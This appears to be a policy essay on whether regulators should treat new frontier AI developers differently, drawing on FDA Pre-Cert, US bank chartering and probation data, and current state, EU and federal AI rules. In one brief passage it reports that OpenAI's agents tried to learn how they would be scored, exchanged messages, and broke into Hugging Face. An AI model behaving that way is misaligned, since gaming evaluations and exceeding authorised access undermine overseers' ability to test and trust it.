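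The FDA may review an experienced company's drug faster because the company runs better trials, writes a clearer application, or has earned more of the agency's trust. A regulator should welcome better trials. The advantage from clearer applications is mostly harmless, and an agency can help newcomers catch up by meeting them early and telling them what it needs. Trust is the most troubling reason because it could lead reviewers to stop checking too soon.

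The best evidence for trust comes from *Arbiter of science* (2012), which analysed 839 drug applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Companies with higher scientific status got faster approval. Status in unrelated fields had a stronger effect than status in the drug's own field, which suggests that reviewers weren't using status only as a sign of relevant expertise. The advantage also grew after a major drug withdrawal in the industry, when reviewers presumably had most reason to be nervous.

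This is suggestive, but prestigious companies may also have better regulatory staff who submit better paperwork. The sample contained only approved drugs, so it cannot show whether low-status companies were more likely to be refused. Faster approvals are also not necessarily worse. Someone would have to compare the harm these drugs did after approval to know whether the FDA's trust was misplaced.

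*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models a regulator that knows less about a product than the company does. The company decides how much to test the product and whether to submit it. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies, which can test more cheaply, and to reject good products from small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. Tests of a new AI model usually take weeks, so the first case probably fits AI better. This is a reason not to relax checks on established developers merely because they are familiar.

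### An attempt to approve the company instead

The FDA once tried to base approval partly on the company. It regulates some software as a medical device, such as an app that diagnoses a heart condition, and developers may update such software every few weeks. In 2017 the agency started a pilot programme called Pre-Cert, short for precertification. The FDA planned to assess how well a company designs, tests and monitors its software, and then to review the products of good companies more lightly or not at all.

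Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019). There were only nine because an unrelated law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires agencies to get special permission to collect the same information from ten or more organisations.

FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) describes how the full programme would have worked. A team would spend two to five days at the company, talking to staff and examining the company's measurements of its own work, such as the number of critical bugs that customers reported. The company would have to show excellence in five areas: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". It could choose which business unit the FDA would assess, because divisions of a large company can differ greatly.

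A company without a record could still qualify, at a lower level:

| Level | Track record | Software it could sell without review | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited or none | Certain lower-risk products | Shorter review |
| 2 | Proven | Certain lower-risk and moderate-risk products | Shorter review |

Both levels required organisational excellence in all five areas, but a newcomer got less freedom because it had not yet shown that it could deliver and maintain products. This is a sensible way to separate good procedures from proven results. It is also generous, since a company that had never sold a medical product could have put one on the market with no review of the product itself.

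Some people doubted from the start that the FDA had the power to do this. MobiHealthNews' *How many companies stand to benefit from the FDA Pre-Cert program?* reported that a group of senators raised the question in 2018. During the 2019 tests, the agency therefore reviewed products both ways but used only the traditional review to decide whether they could be sold.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the plan was "not practical to implement" under existing law. The main problem was that American law classifies devices, not the companies that make them. To comply, the FDA had to limit the pilot to a route for new types of device, and few of the participants' products fitted. Any special conditions it set for one of those products would also have applied to every equivalent device, including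 those from companies it had never assessed. It could not make participants provide more information than the law already required, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

One expert who had warned the FDA about its legal powers felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. But new legislation would have removed only some of the difficulties. The FDA also found that assessing a company could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to determine which ones it could safely approve based only on an assessment of the company.

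A more avoidable fault of the early assessments was that the FDA had not set its criteria in advance, so the results were too vague to support a decision. The brief summaries it gave reviewers of a company's assessment raised more questions than they answered. Reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or the full details.

The pilot produced some useful advice for judging a company without a long record. The FDA learned more from measurements showing that a procedure worked over time than from reading the procedure. It also distinguished companies that merely followed their written processes from those that could give an example of their own data leading them to improve a product. An AI inspector could ask a new developer for such an example within months of its first training run.

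The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot did not test its central assumption that companies with good development processes make safer products. It could not have done so with only nine volunteer companies, several of them already successful. The pilot is therefore weak evidence against assessing companies, but it gives regulators no grounds for letting such an assessment replace a test of the product.

### Where pills and AI models differ

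A frontier AI regulator could fairly easily adopt the FDA's principle of requiring fresh evidence for each product, but drug trials would be much harder to copy. Under that principle, the regulator can test a new developer's first model as strictly as an established developer's tenth.

An approved drug should contain the same molecule that was tested in its trials, and factory inspections help ensure that it does. A developer can also freeze a version of an AI model, and copies of a file vary less than pills do. But the model's behavior also depends on its instructions and the tools it can use. Developers often replace their models within months, and outsiders can retrain an open-weight model however they like. Phase 3 trials alone can take years, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete.

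Drug trials also have endpoints, which are measurable outcomes that the sponsor names in advance, such as a stroke or a death within a year. A biological attack can't be the endpoint of a trial, so AI testers have to use substitutes, such as whether a model answers questions that would help someone make a weapon. Drug regulators sometimes accept substitutes too, such as lower blood pressure in place of fewer strokes, but they can check later whether patients had fewer strokes. Unlike a drug, an AI model can also try to find out how it will be scored, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

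Staged deployment of an AI model provides less assurance than a drug trial with the same number of people. The calculation that made 3,000 patients so informative assumes that one patient's bad reaction has no effect on another's, which is normally true. But AI users can share a trick for getting past a model's restrictions, so a model might behave well with its first 3,000 users and badly with thousands more the day after someone publishes the trick. Agents can also affect one another, as OpenAI's did by exchanging messages before the Hugging Face attack. And the people a model harms may never have used it, whereas trial volunteers have agreed to take the risk.

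These differences make an AI developer's history matter more than a drug company's. In Carpenter's model, an unknown company is at only a small disadvantage when its product's trials are long and informative, but at a much larger one when they are short. Tests of AI models are short and leave many questions open. Even a regulator that meant to treat developers equally would be tempted to fill the gaps with what it already knew about each one, and it knows least about new entrants.

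## How do bank regulators admit a new bank?

A bank regulator has to judge the company more than the product. A new bank's loans take years to go wrong, so no trial before opening could show whether it lends well, and once it opens it holds other people's money. American regulators therefore vet the founders and business plan of a newly chartered, or "de novo", bank before it opens, then supervise it more closely than an older bank for its first few years.

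### Getting permission to open

A new American bank needs a charter and deposit insurance. The charter, its licence to operate, comes from a state government or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The insurance comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers when a bank fails. According to an FDIC letter, the factors the agency must consider by law include the bank's finances and earnings prospects, the risk to the insurance fund and "the general character of management".

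The closest thing a new bank has to a track record is its managers' careers. *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, 2022) reports that founders must recruit experienced senior managers and a board that includes two outside directors with banking experience. They must also submit a business plan for the first three years.

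In August 2026 the FDIC reorganised this process to encourage new banks. Under its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), an applicant that meets the requirements gets a contingent authorisation within 120 days and an approval within the following 12 months. The law firm Davis Polk's *FDIC announces new review process for deposit insurance applications* (2026) describes the steps. FDIC staff read the plan and start background checks on directors and senior executives in the first 30 days, and interview the founders within 90. After the contingent authorisation, the founders appoint the remaining staff, sign contracts with suppliers and write their risk policies, all of which the FDIC also reviews. Examiners visit about a month before the planned opening. The bank must open within 18 months of the contingent authorisation.

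This order lets the founders learn whether their plan is acceptable before they spend most of the money, and it lets the regulator see the organisation they built as well as the one they described. Davis Polk stresses that the FDIC has changed its timetable but not its standards.

### The first three years

A new bank has to hold more capital than an established one. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. The FDIC expects founders to raise enough at the start to keep capital at or above 8 per cent of assets throughout the first three years. Suppose a bank plans to have $150 million in assets by the end of its third year and expects to lose $3 million before then. It needs $12 million in capital at the end to meet the 8 per cent requirement, so it has to start with $15 million.

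The requirement therefore grows with the founders' ambitions. The OCC can also ask for more capital if a plan is unusual or complex. A community bank that offers traditional products in a small area under experienced managers would generally not need extra capital, according to OCC guidance quoted in American Banker's *Digital-first VALT bank seeks denovo charter in Idaho*. An inexperienced AI developer could likewise face lighter demands if its plans were modest.

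Examiners also visit new banks more often. They carry out a targeted examination within six months of opening and a full one within twelve. Full examinations then follow every year until the bank has had three and is at least three years old, whereas a healthy community bank normally goes 18 months between examinations. Supervisors limit the dividends a new bank can pay. The FDIC usually requires a new bank to follow its approved plan for three years and give advance notice of any major change.

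Jones and colleagues explain why supervisors regard new banks as riskier, and some of their reasons would apply to AI developers. Managers who learned their trade at established banks may not be prepared to build a new one. The bank's procedures are unsettled, and it may keep revising them as its business changes. It may also attract borrowers whom older banks have turned down. Similarly, a new AI developer could attract users whom other companies have banned for misuse.

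### From three years to seven and back

The length of this closer supervision has changed in response to events. Until 2009, the FDIC applied it for three years to the new banks it oversaw, mainly state nonmember banks, which have a state charter and have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The financial crisis then showed that many young banks were weak. American Banker's *New-Bank Probation Extended, Intensified* reported that more than a quarter of the 81 banks that had failed so far in 2009 had opened after 2000.

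In August 2009 the FDIC extended the period of extra supervision to seven years because most failures among recent newcomers had come between their fourth and seventh years, after that supervision had ended (FDIC, 2009). It examined new banks every year throughout the seven years and required them to submit a new plan for years four to seven before the end of their third year. Banks also needed permission for any material change of plan, whereas before they only had to give notice. A bank that made such a change without permission risked a fine.

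The letter listed what troubled new banks had in common, including rapid growth, funding that could be withdrawn quickly, departures from the approved plan and little oversight of outside firms. The change also applied to banks that had already opened. It generally exempted subsidiaries of holding companies that met the FDIC's conditions. A parent's money and experience in another industry would not show that an AI subsidiary could test a dangerous model, so having a large, well-run parent would not by itself justify a similar exemption.

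The FDIC went back to a three-year period in April 2016. JD Supra's *FDIC rescinds de novo period extension* (2016) explains that the agency had adopted the longer period in a crisis and had since strengthened its rules for all banks. The FDIC also wanted more applicants. Its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said applications had fallen "to a trickle", according to American Banker. The Federal Reserve kept a five-year period for the state banks it supervises until 2020, then moved to three as well, so three years is now the standard period at the federal agencies.

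### When new banks fail

Robert DeYoung, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found in *Birth, growth, and life or death of newly chartered banks* that the typical new bank lost money for about 18 months and stayed less profitable than older banks for about a decade. It also grew by some 20 per cent a year in its first three years. Early losses reduced its capital while its lending grew, so by the third year its capital cushion was proportionally no larger than an older bank's.

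DeYoung measured the danger with a Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + capital ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets.

The return on assets is a year's profit divided by the bank's total assets. The score is the number of standard deviations profits would have to fall below average to wipe out the bank's capital, so a low score means a fragile bank.

| Age of bank | Return on assets | Capital ÷ assets | Standard deviation of return | Z-score |
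|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 0.06% | 12.3% | 2.1% | 6.0 |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.50% | 8.1% | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| 6 to 10 years | 0.74% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 4.3 |
| 11 to 14 years | 0.89% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 5.7 |
| Over 14 years | 0.97% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 7.5 |

Banks aged three to five were the most fragile, although they earned much more than the youngest ones. The random-walk model of new firms predicts this pattern, because a firm's starting capital hides early weakness until the money runs low. The youngest banks also had almost no bad loans, because borrowers who have just passed a credit check rarely stop paying in the first few months. A new bank's clean record therefore partly reflects how little time there has been for anything to go wrong.

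DeYoung followed 303 banks that opened in 1985 and 2,350 small established ones. By the end of 1998, 16.5 per cent of the new banks and 7.9 per cent of the old ones had failed. None of the new banks failed at first, and their failure rate stayed below the older banks' for about three years before rising well above it.

DeYoung, Hasan and Hunter repeated the exercise in *The Determinants of De Novo Bank Survival* with 656 banks from 1984 and 1985. The new banks were less likely to fail than established ones at first, equally likely after about five years and twice as likely after about seven. New and established banks failed for much the same reasons, including fast growth, risky loans and high overheads, but these did more damage at new banks.

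However, the banks that opened in 1985 reached the years when new banks are most likely to fail just as American bank failures peaked. *For How Long Are Newly Chartered Banks Financially Fragile?* (DeYoung 2000) separated the effect of age from that of the economy by comparing 1,664 banks that opened at different times between 1980 and 1985. On average, they became as likely to fail as established banks after about four years and twice as likely after about eight. Banks that opened in 1984–85 followed an extreme version of this pattern, but those that opened in 1980–81, which had several more years to mature before the downturn, failed at about the same rate as established banks.

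So new banks were more vulnerable, but they usually failed only when the economy was bad. The pattern recurred in the next crisis. Lee and Yom (2016), in *The Entry, Performance, and Risk Profile of De Novo Banks*, traced 1,042 community banks that opened between 2000 and 2008. By September 2014, 133 of them (12.8 per cent) had failed, compared with 4.9 per cent of small established banks. Almost all the failures came after 2008. Many of the failed banks had lent heavily to builders and developers, and 42 of the 133 were in Georgia.

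Lee and Yom also found that capital, earnings and loan quality all started to worsen roughly three years before a bank failed. The banks were a little over seven years old on average when they failed, so the first signs typically appeared in the fifth year, after a three-year period of close supervision would have ended.

### When should probation end?

The parameters that DeYoung published for the banks of 1985 make it possible to estimate how much a given length of probation would miss. The model first estimates the share of new banks that will ever fail, which was about 20 per cent, and then how those failures spread out over time. The fraction that have happened by quarter *t* is

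*F*(*t*) = (*λt*)^*p* / (1 + (*λt*)^*p*),

where *λ* sets how soon failures come, *p* sets how closely they bunch together, and the estimates were *λ* = 0.0474 and *p* = 5.02. After 12 quarters *λt* is 0.57, which gives a fraction of just under 6 per cent.

| Length of probation | Eventual failures that come later |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 94% |
| 5 years | 57% |
| 7 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 4% |

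These figures overstate the case for a long probation because they cover the banks that opened at the worst time. In calmer years, fewer banks would fail at any age. But a regulator can't know when it admits a bank how soon the next downturn will come, and the table shows that three years of good behaviour were almost useless for predicting whether a bank would survive one.

Jones and colleagues defend three years with a different test. They trained a statistical model on half of their banks to tell those in their first three years from those at least 14 years old, using measures such as profits, capital and loan growth. They then applied it to the other half. Under the model, a typical bank between two and three years old had a 60 per cent probability of being new. After three years, most banks fell below 42 per cent, which the data suggested as the dividing line between new and established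 banks.

The Kansas City article tests how closely new banks resemble established ones, though, and does not check whether banks that look established are safer. In its model, plenty of capital and few bad loans are signs of a new bank, so a bank comes to look mature partly because its capital has shrunk and its borrowers have begun to default. DeYoung found that banks become more likely to fail at this stage. The result is therefore a fair description of when banks stop looking new, but weak evidence that supervisors can safely relax.

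There is still a good argument for keeping the period of close supervision short. Supervision costs money, and 87 per cent of the banks Lee and Yom studied did not fail, even though they went through the worst financial crisis in decades. Jones and colleagues found that some banks matured well before three years and others well after, and suggest that supervisors consider performance as well as age.

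In the 1990s, the Federal Reserve examined a new bank every six months until the bank had earned a strong rating twice in a row. The flaw in relying on performance alone is that a bank could earn both ratings in its first year, while its starting capital still protected it and its loans were too new to go bad. It would be better to continue the frequent exams until the bank has made steady profits for a few years with a capital ratio no higher than that of older banks.

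For an AI developer, the comparable moment would come after its first large funding round had stopped shielding it from commercial pressure and it had released models that many people relied on. A supervisor could relax some checks earlier if it kept monitoring the developer remotely. The FDIC did this when its formal period for new banks was three years. Its offsite monitoring, which relied on data rather than visits, counted banks as young until they were eight years old (Yom 2005, *Recently Chartered Banks' Vulnerability to Real Estate Crisis*).

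The evidence on capital is less clear. DeYoung, Hasan and Hunter found that low capital made doomed banks fail sooner but did not predict which banks would fail. If so, extra capital gives the supervisor time to deal with a troubled bank but does not make the bank sounder. In the larger sample, DeYoung found that new banks with little starting capital were more likely to fail. That finding deserves more weight, but extra time helps a supervisor either way.

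Banks can also weaken supervision by switching supervisors. Whalen (2012), in *Recent De Novo Bank Failures*, followed 1,015 banks that opened between 1996 and 2003, of which more than 7 per cent changed their main federal supervisor. National banks that switched to a state charter, and state banks that changed federal supervisors, were significantly more likely to fail than banks that had held a state charter from the start and kept the same supervisor. Weak banks may have sought a more lenient supervisor, or the new supervisor may have missed problems that the old one knew about. Whalen worked at the OCC, which had lost most of the banks that changed charters, and this may have biased the study, but a 2010 law addressed the same concern by letting a weak bank's current supervisor block its move. An AI developer that could choose among several states' regimes could weaken oversight in the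 same way.

### The missing banks

Founders almost stopped opening banks after the crisis. The OCC's own count, OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), shows how far national charters fell.

| Year | Applications | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 138 | 116 |
| 2007 | 47 | 40 |
| 2010 | 15 | 9 |
| 2011–2016, all six years | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| 2026, to August 5 | 22 | 14 |

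State charters dried up too. National Law Review's *De Novo Bank Formation* (2016) counted only eight new community banks of any kind since 2011.

Community bankers blame regulation. *How to encourage de novo bank formation*, from their trade association, the ICBA, points to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis. It also says founders could once open a bank with $7 million to $9 million and now need $25 million to $30 million. Jones and colleagues cite an FDIC count of 157 substantive rule changes for small banks between 2008 and 2019, or one every 28 days. The fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small new banks.

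The rival explanation is low interest rates. A small bank earns most of its income from the gap between its loan and deposit rates. Deposit rates cannot fall far below zero, so the gap narrows when interest rates are very low, as they were for most of the decade after 2008. In 2014 Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated from earlier patterns of bank formation that at least three-quarters of the fall in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation.

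Their estimate was plausible at the time, but later events cast some doubt on it. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5 per cent in 2023, yet BauerFinancial's *De Novo Banks Gain Momentum* (2026) counted only six new banks that year and six in 2024. Low rates may have started the shortage of new banks, but they cannot be the only reason it continued.

The decline may also have begun earlier. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, reports that research traces it to well before 2008 and suggests that even sharp deregulation would not restore the old numbers. Approvals of national bank charters fell by about two-thirds between 1998 and 2007, but partly because founders chose state charters instead. Whalen links their choice to a change in the OCC's fees. Lee and Yom count 151 new community banks in 2006, almost as many as in 2000.

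The seven-year probation probably explains little of the shortage of new banks. It applied to banks under the FDIC's supervision and not to national banks, yet the OCC approved only three new national banks in six years. New banks also remained scarce after the FDIC cut the probation back to three years. Heavier rules for all banks, higher starting capital and a cautious attitude towards applicants are more likely causes, because they affected every founder.

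The recent increase fits that view. Orrick's *FFIEC issues statement in support of de novo depository institution formation* (2026) reports that the federal banking regulators jointly promised faster and more predictable decisions in June 2026. By early August, the OCC had already approved more charters than in any full year since 2008. Applicants may have come forward because they expected regulators to be more receptive. The increase is recent, though, and the economy could also have contributed.

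An AI regulator could likewise close the industry to newcomers without meaning to, and might not know for years which of its rules did it. However, raising $30 million in capital is a serious obstacle for a group of local investors but would be a minor one for a company as well funded as SSI. Delay and uncertainty about the outcome would be more likely to discourage a frontier AI developer.

### Opening with a restricted licence

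Britain and Australia have tried to reduce the cost of entry by letting a new bank start with a limited licence. Britain's two financial regulators introduced an option called mobilisation in 2013. A bank that has a sound plan but has not finished building its systems can get a restricted licence early, then take up to a year to complete the work. During that time it can usually hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits. When it has met the remaining conditions, the regulators lift the restrictions.

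Mobilisation mainly helps new banks raise money. Investors hesitate to pay for a bank's technology and staff until they know it will get a licence, and regulators hesitate to license a bank that has neither. The early licence reassures investors at almost no risk to the public. Regulators learn little from this stage about how the bank treats customers, because £50,000 in deposits is barely enough to test the accounts of a few employees and friends.

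Monzo, an app-based bank, went through mobilisation in 2016 and 2017 and later gained millions of customers. In 2025 one of the regulators fined it £21 million because its checks against financial crime had not kept pace with its growth. It had also signed up more than 34,000 high-risk customers after the regulator told it not to. The first-year restrictions could not have revealed a weakness that came from rapid growth several years later.

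In July 2025 the British government announced plans for provisional licences, which would let young financial firms begin some regulated business before they qualify for full authorisation. Unlike mobilisation, which is designed for banks, the plan was for financial start-ups in general.

Australia's scheme gave new banks more scope to operate before they were fully licensed. From 2018 its banking regulator, APRA, offered a restricted licence for up to two years. The holder could accept up to A$2 million in deposits, with no more than A$250,000 from any one customer, and needed A$3 million in capital plus a reserve to pay for closing down. It had to qualify for a full licence in that time or leave banking.

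Xinja, another app-based bank, received a restricted licence in December 2018 and a full one nine months later. In January 2020 it launched a savings account with an unusually high interest rate, which quickly attracted hundreds of millions of dollars in deposits. But Xinja had not started lending, so it was paying interest on those deposits and earning very little from them. An investment it was counting on did not arrive. In December 2020 it announced that it would return all its deposits and give up its licence.

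Xinja had qualified through the restricted stage without showing that it could earn income. In 2021 APRA changed the rules so that a new bank must launch both a deposit product and a product that earns income, at least on a small scale, before it can get a full licence. APRA also clarified how much capital it expected at each stage and asked for more detailed plans for leaving the industry. It wanted founders to concentrate more on building a bank that would last and less on winning the licence.

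A trial stage provides evidence only about the activities it includes. An AI developer that spent a year offering a chatbot to a few thousand people would have shown very little about its ability to supervise agents that write and run their own code.

### Planning the exit before the entry

Xinja failed as a business, but its depositors got their money back. So did Volt's depositors when that bank, the first company to get an Australian restricted licence, closed in 2022. Both banks could repay everyone because they decided to stop early, while they still had enough money. Regulators call this a solvent exit.

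Since 2021 British regulators have generally expected a new bank to hold a capital buffer worth about six months of its running costs, so that it has time to find a buyer or close in an orderly way. Since October 2025 all but the largest British banks and building societies have also had to prepare for a solvent exit while they are healthy. Each must work out which signs would show that it should exit, how it would repay depositors, what could get in the way and how much the exit would cost.

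Such a plan is useful because people who run a failing company tend to believe that the next investor will save it. A warning level they agreed to in better times makes it harder to keep waiting. American regulators ask the largest banks for these plans but generally not small new ones, because the FDIC can take over a failed bank, often selling it to another bank over a weekend. No agency has that power over AI developers, so a plan for winding down would matter more for them than for a small American bank.

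### Failures that the public can afford

DeYoung argued that regulators would be mistaken to demand enough capital to prevent almost all failures among new banks. The failure of a small bank costs society little, while requirements that high would keep out competitors that serve small businesses and restrain larger banks' prices.

Lee and Yom's figures support this. The 133 failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $8.9 billion, or about $67 million each. New banks made up 27 per cent of the failures between 2008 and 2015 but only 14.3 per cent of the cost, and one larger bank, IndyMac, cost more than all of them combined. In September 2015, 634 of the new banks were still operating, with $214 billion in loans. Lee and Yom did not try to calculate whether the benefits exceeded the costs, but $8.9 billion looks like a tolerable price.

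Bank failures are this cheap partly because of how banking works. The newcomers that failed held an average of $216 million in assets, and a bank of that size cannot cost its depositors much more than that. Insurance covers most depositors, and other banks fund it through their premiums. Customers can move to another bank within days.

Much of this still applies to an AI developer that simply runs out of money. Its investors lose what they put in, and its customers switch to another model. A regulator should accept such failures as readily as DeYoung accepts those of small banks, as long as someone keeps the model weights secure while the company closes.

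A serious accident is different because the company's size doesn't limit the harm. A developer worth $200 million could release a model that helps someone start an epidemic, and no fund could compensate the victims as the FDIC compensates depositors. A regulator also can't count on spreading the risk across many small developers. The new banks in Georgia failed together because they had made the same kind of loan, and AI entrants that train on one another's outputs or build on the same open-weight model could similarly share a flaw.

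Bank regulators demand more of the largest banks, whose collapse could bring down others. For frontier AI, the corresponding measure is what a model can do, so a young company with very few customers could already meet the threshold for stricter requirements.

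## Which AI safety rules reach a new developer today?

No current frontier AI law takes a developer's age into account. The American states with such laws classify companies by training compute and revenue, while the European Union relies mainly on compute. A start-up usually has the compute long before the revenue, so its duties differ sharply between regimes.

Suppose a start-up is 18 months old in December 2026. It has raised $3 billion, has no revenue and has just trained its first model, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It plans to release the model in America and Europe in March 2027. Suppose also that an established developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with the same compute and plans to release it at the same time.

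### California's two tiers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold, so a company like SSI could come under the law before it releases anything. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

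The start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has four main duties:

- It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.
- It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
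- It must not punish or silence safety staff who report a serious danger.

The transparency report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The start-up could provide all this without mentioning any safety tests. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The start-up would not have to report the theft of its model's weights if nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed.

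The established developer has the same four duties and several heavier ones. It must publish a safety framework and follow it. Its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

Only large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up that concealed an incident would break the law but would not owe that penalty. The attorney general might try to use California's general law on unfair business practices instead, and employees who suffered retaliation could sue.

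The start-up also doesn't have to register, so the state might first hear of the company when it releases its model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Those sources are likely to be weakest at a new company. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents, and a start-up may not have hired any yet.

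### New York and Illinois from January

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same compute and revenue tests as California's law. The start-up will have to produce the same short transparency report as in California, but New York will require it to report incidents within 72 hours.

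Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York allows higher penalties than California, up to $3 million for a repeat violation, but dropped the original act's special protection for whistleblowers. The penalties again apply only to large developers.

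An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and the law doesn't limit that power to large developers. The state could therefore ask start-ups for more information without passing another law, though it would have trouble penalising one that refused.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law uses the same coverage tests as the other two states. The whistleblower rules and a disclosure statement for large developers start in January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General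 Assembly) gives no later date for the basic transparency report, so the start-up should assume it owes one from January 2027.

The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted version. A company that grows into the "large" category gets 90 days before the audit requirement applies. This grace period is the closest any of the three states comes to a special rule for newcomers, but it covers companies of any age that have recently become rich enough to count as large.

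### Europe's notice and baseline

The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The start-up's model took 20 times that much. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

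A company that plans to offer such a model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can be due before training ends, so the EU is the only one of these regimes in which a regulator is sure to hear from a new developer that complies before it releases the model. Both companies must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

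These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is about $600 million for the established developer and €15 million for the start-up. The start-up's maximum fine is less than 1 per cent of what it has raised, so the Commission's power to keep a model off the European market is probably the bigger threat.

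Most companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act another way. Under the code, a developer of a model with systemic risk must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, generally before release. It must also use qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

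Smaller firms get some relief, mainly simpler reporting and help from the AI Office. The EU usually counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. With 200 employees and no sales, the start-up could qualify as medium-sized despite its $3 billion. It doesn't need the relief, but granting it does little harm because the company would still have to assess its model's risks.

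The most important difference between the two companies in Europe comes from their earlier models. Under the code, a company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if it shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already had a full assessment. The company must know the reference model well, which it is presumed to do if the model is its own. The established developer may have several models that qualify, while the start-up has none, though it might be able to use another company's open-weight model if it had enough information about it.

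This is the only rule in any of these regimes that requires more of a developer because it has no track record. The requirement is defensible because it asks for more proof that the newcomer meets the same standard. The rule's weakness is that "similarly" allows established developers small increases in risk, which could add up over a long series of comparisons. NASA gradually came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle in much the same way.

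### Testing and promises in Washington

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, though a bipartisan draft in the House would define frontier models. Federal oversight depends on voluntary tests and companies' promises.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop tests of whether American models could break into critical software. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that companies would submit models voluntarily and that Trump reportedly wanted them 30 days before public release. Some developers also work voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

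Nothing obliges the start-up to submit its model, but refusing could still bring government restrictions. The same administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable model and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Officials could try similar measures against the start-up, which would have less experience of negotiating with them.

Newcomers may also have had little say in the federal criteria. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* (2026) relays a TechTimes investigation that found OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were helping to set the thresholds for review. This second-hand account calls the review mandatory, while SiliconANGLE describes it as voluntary. If it is right about who took part, the thresholds may suit companies that already have large testing teams.

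The promises date from September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce them.

The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies have now accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing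 their work.

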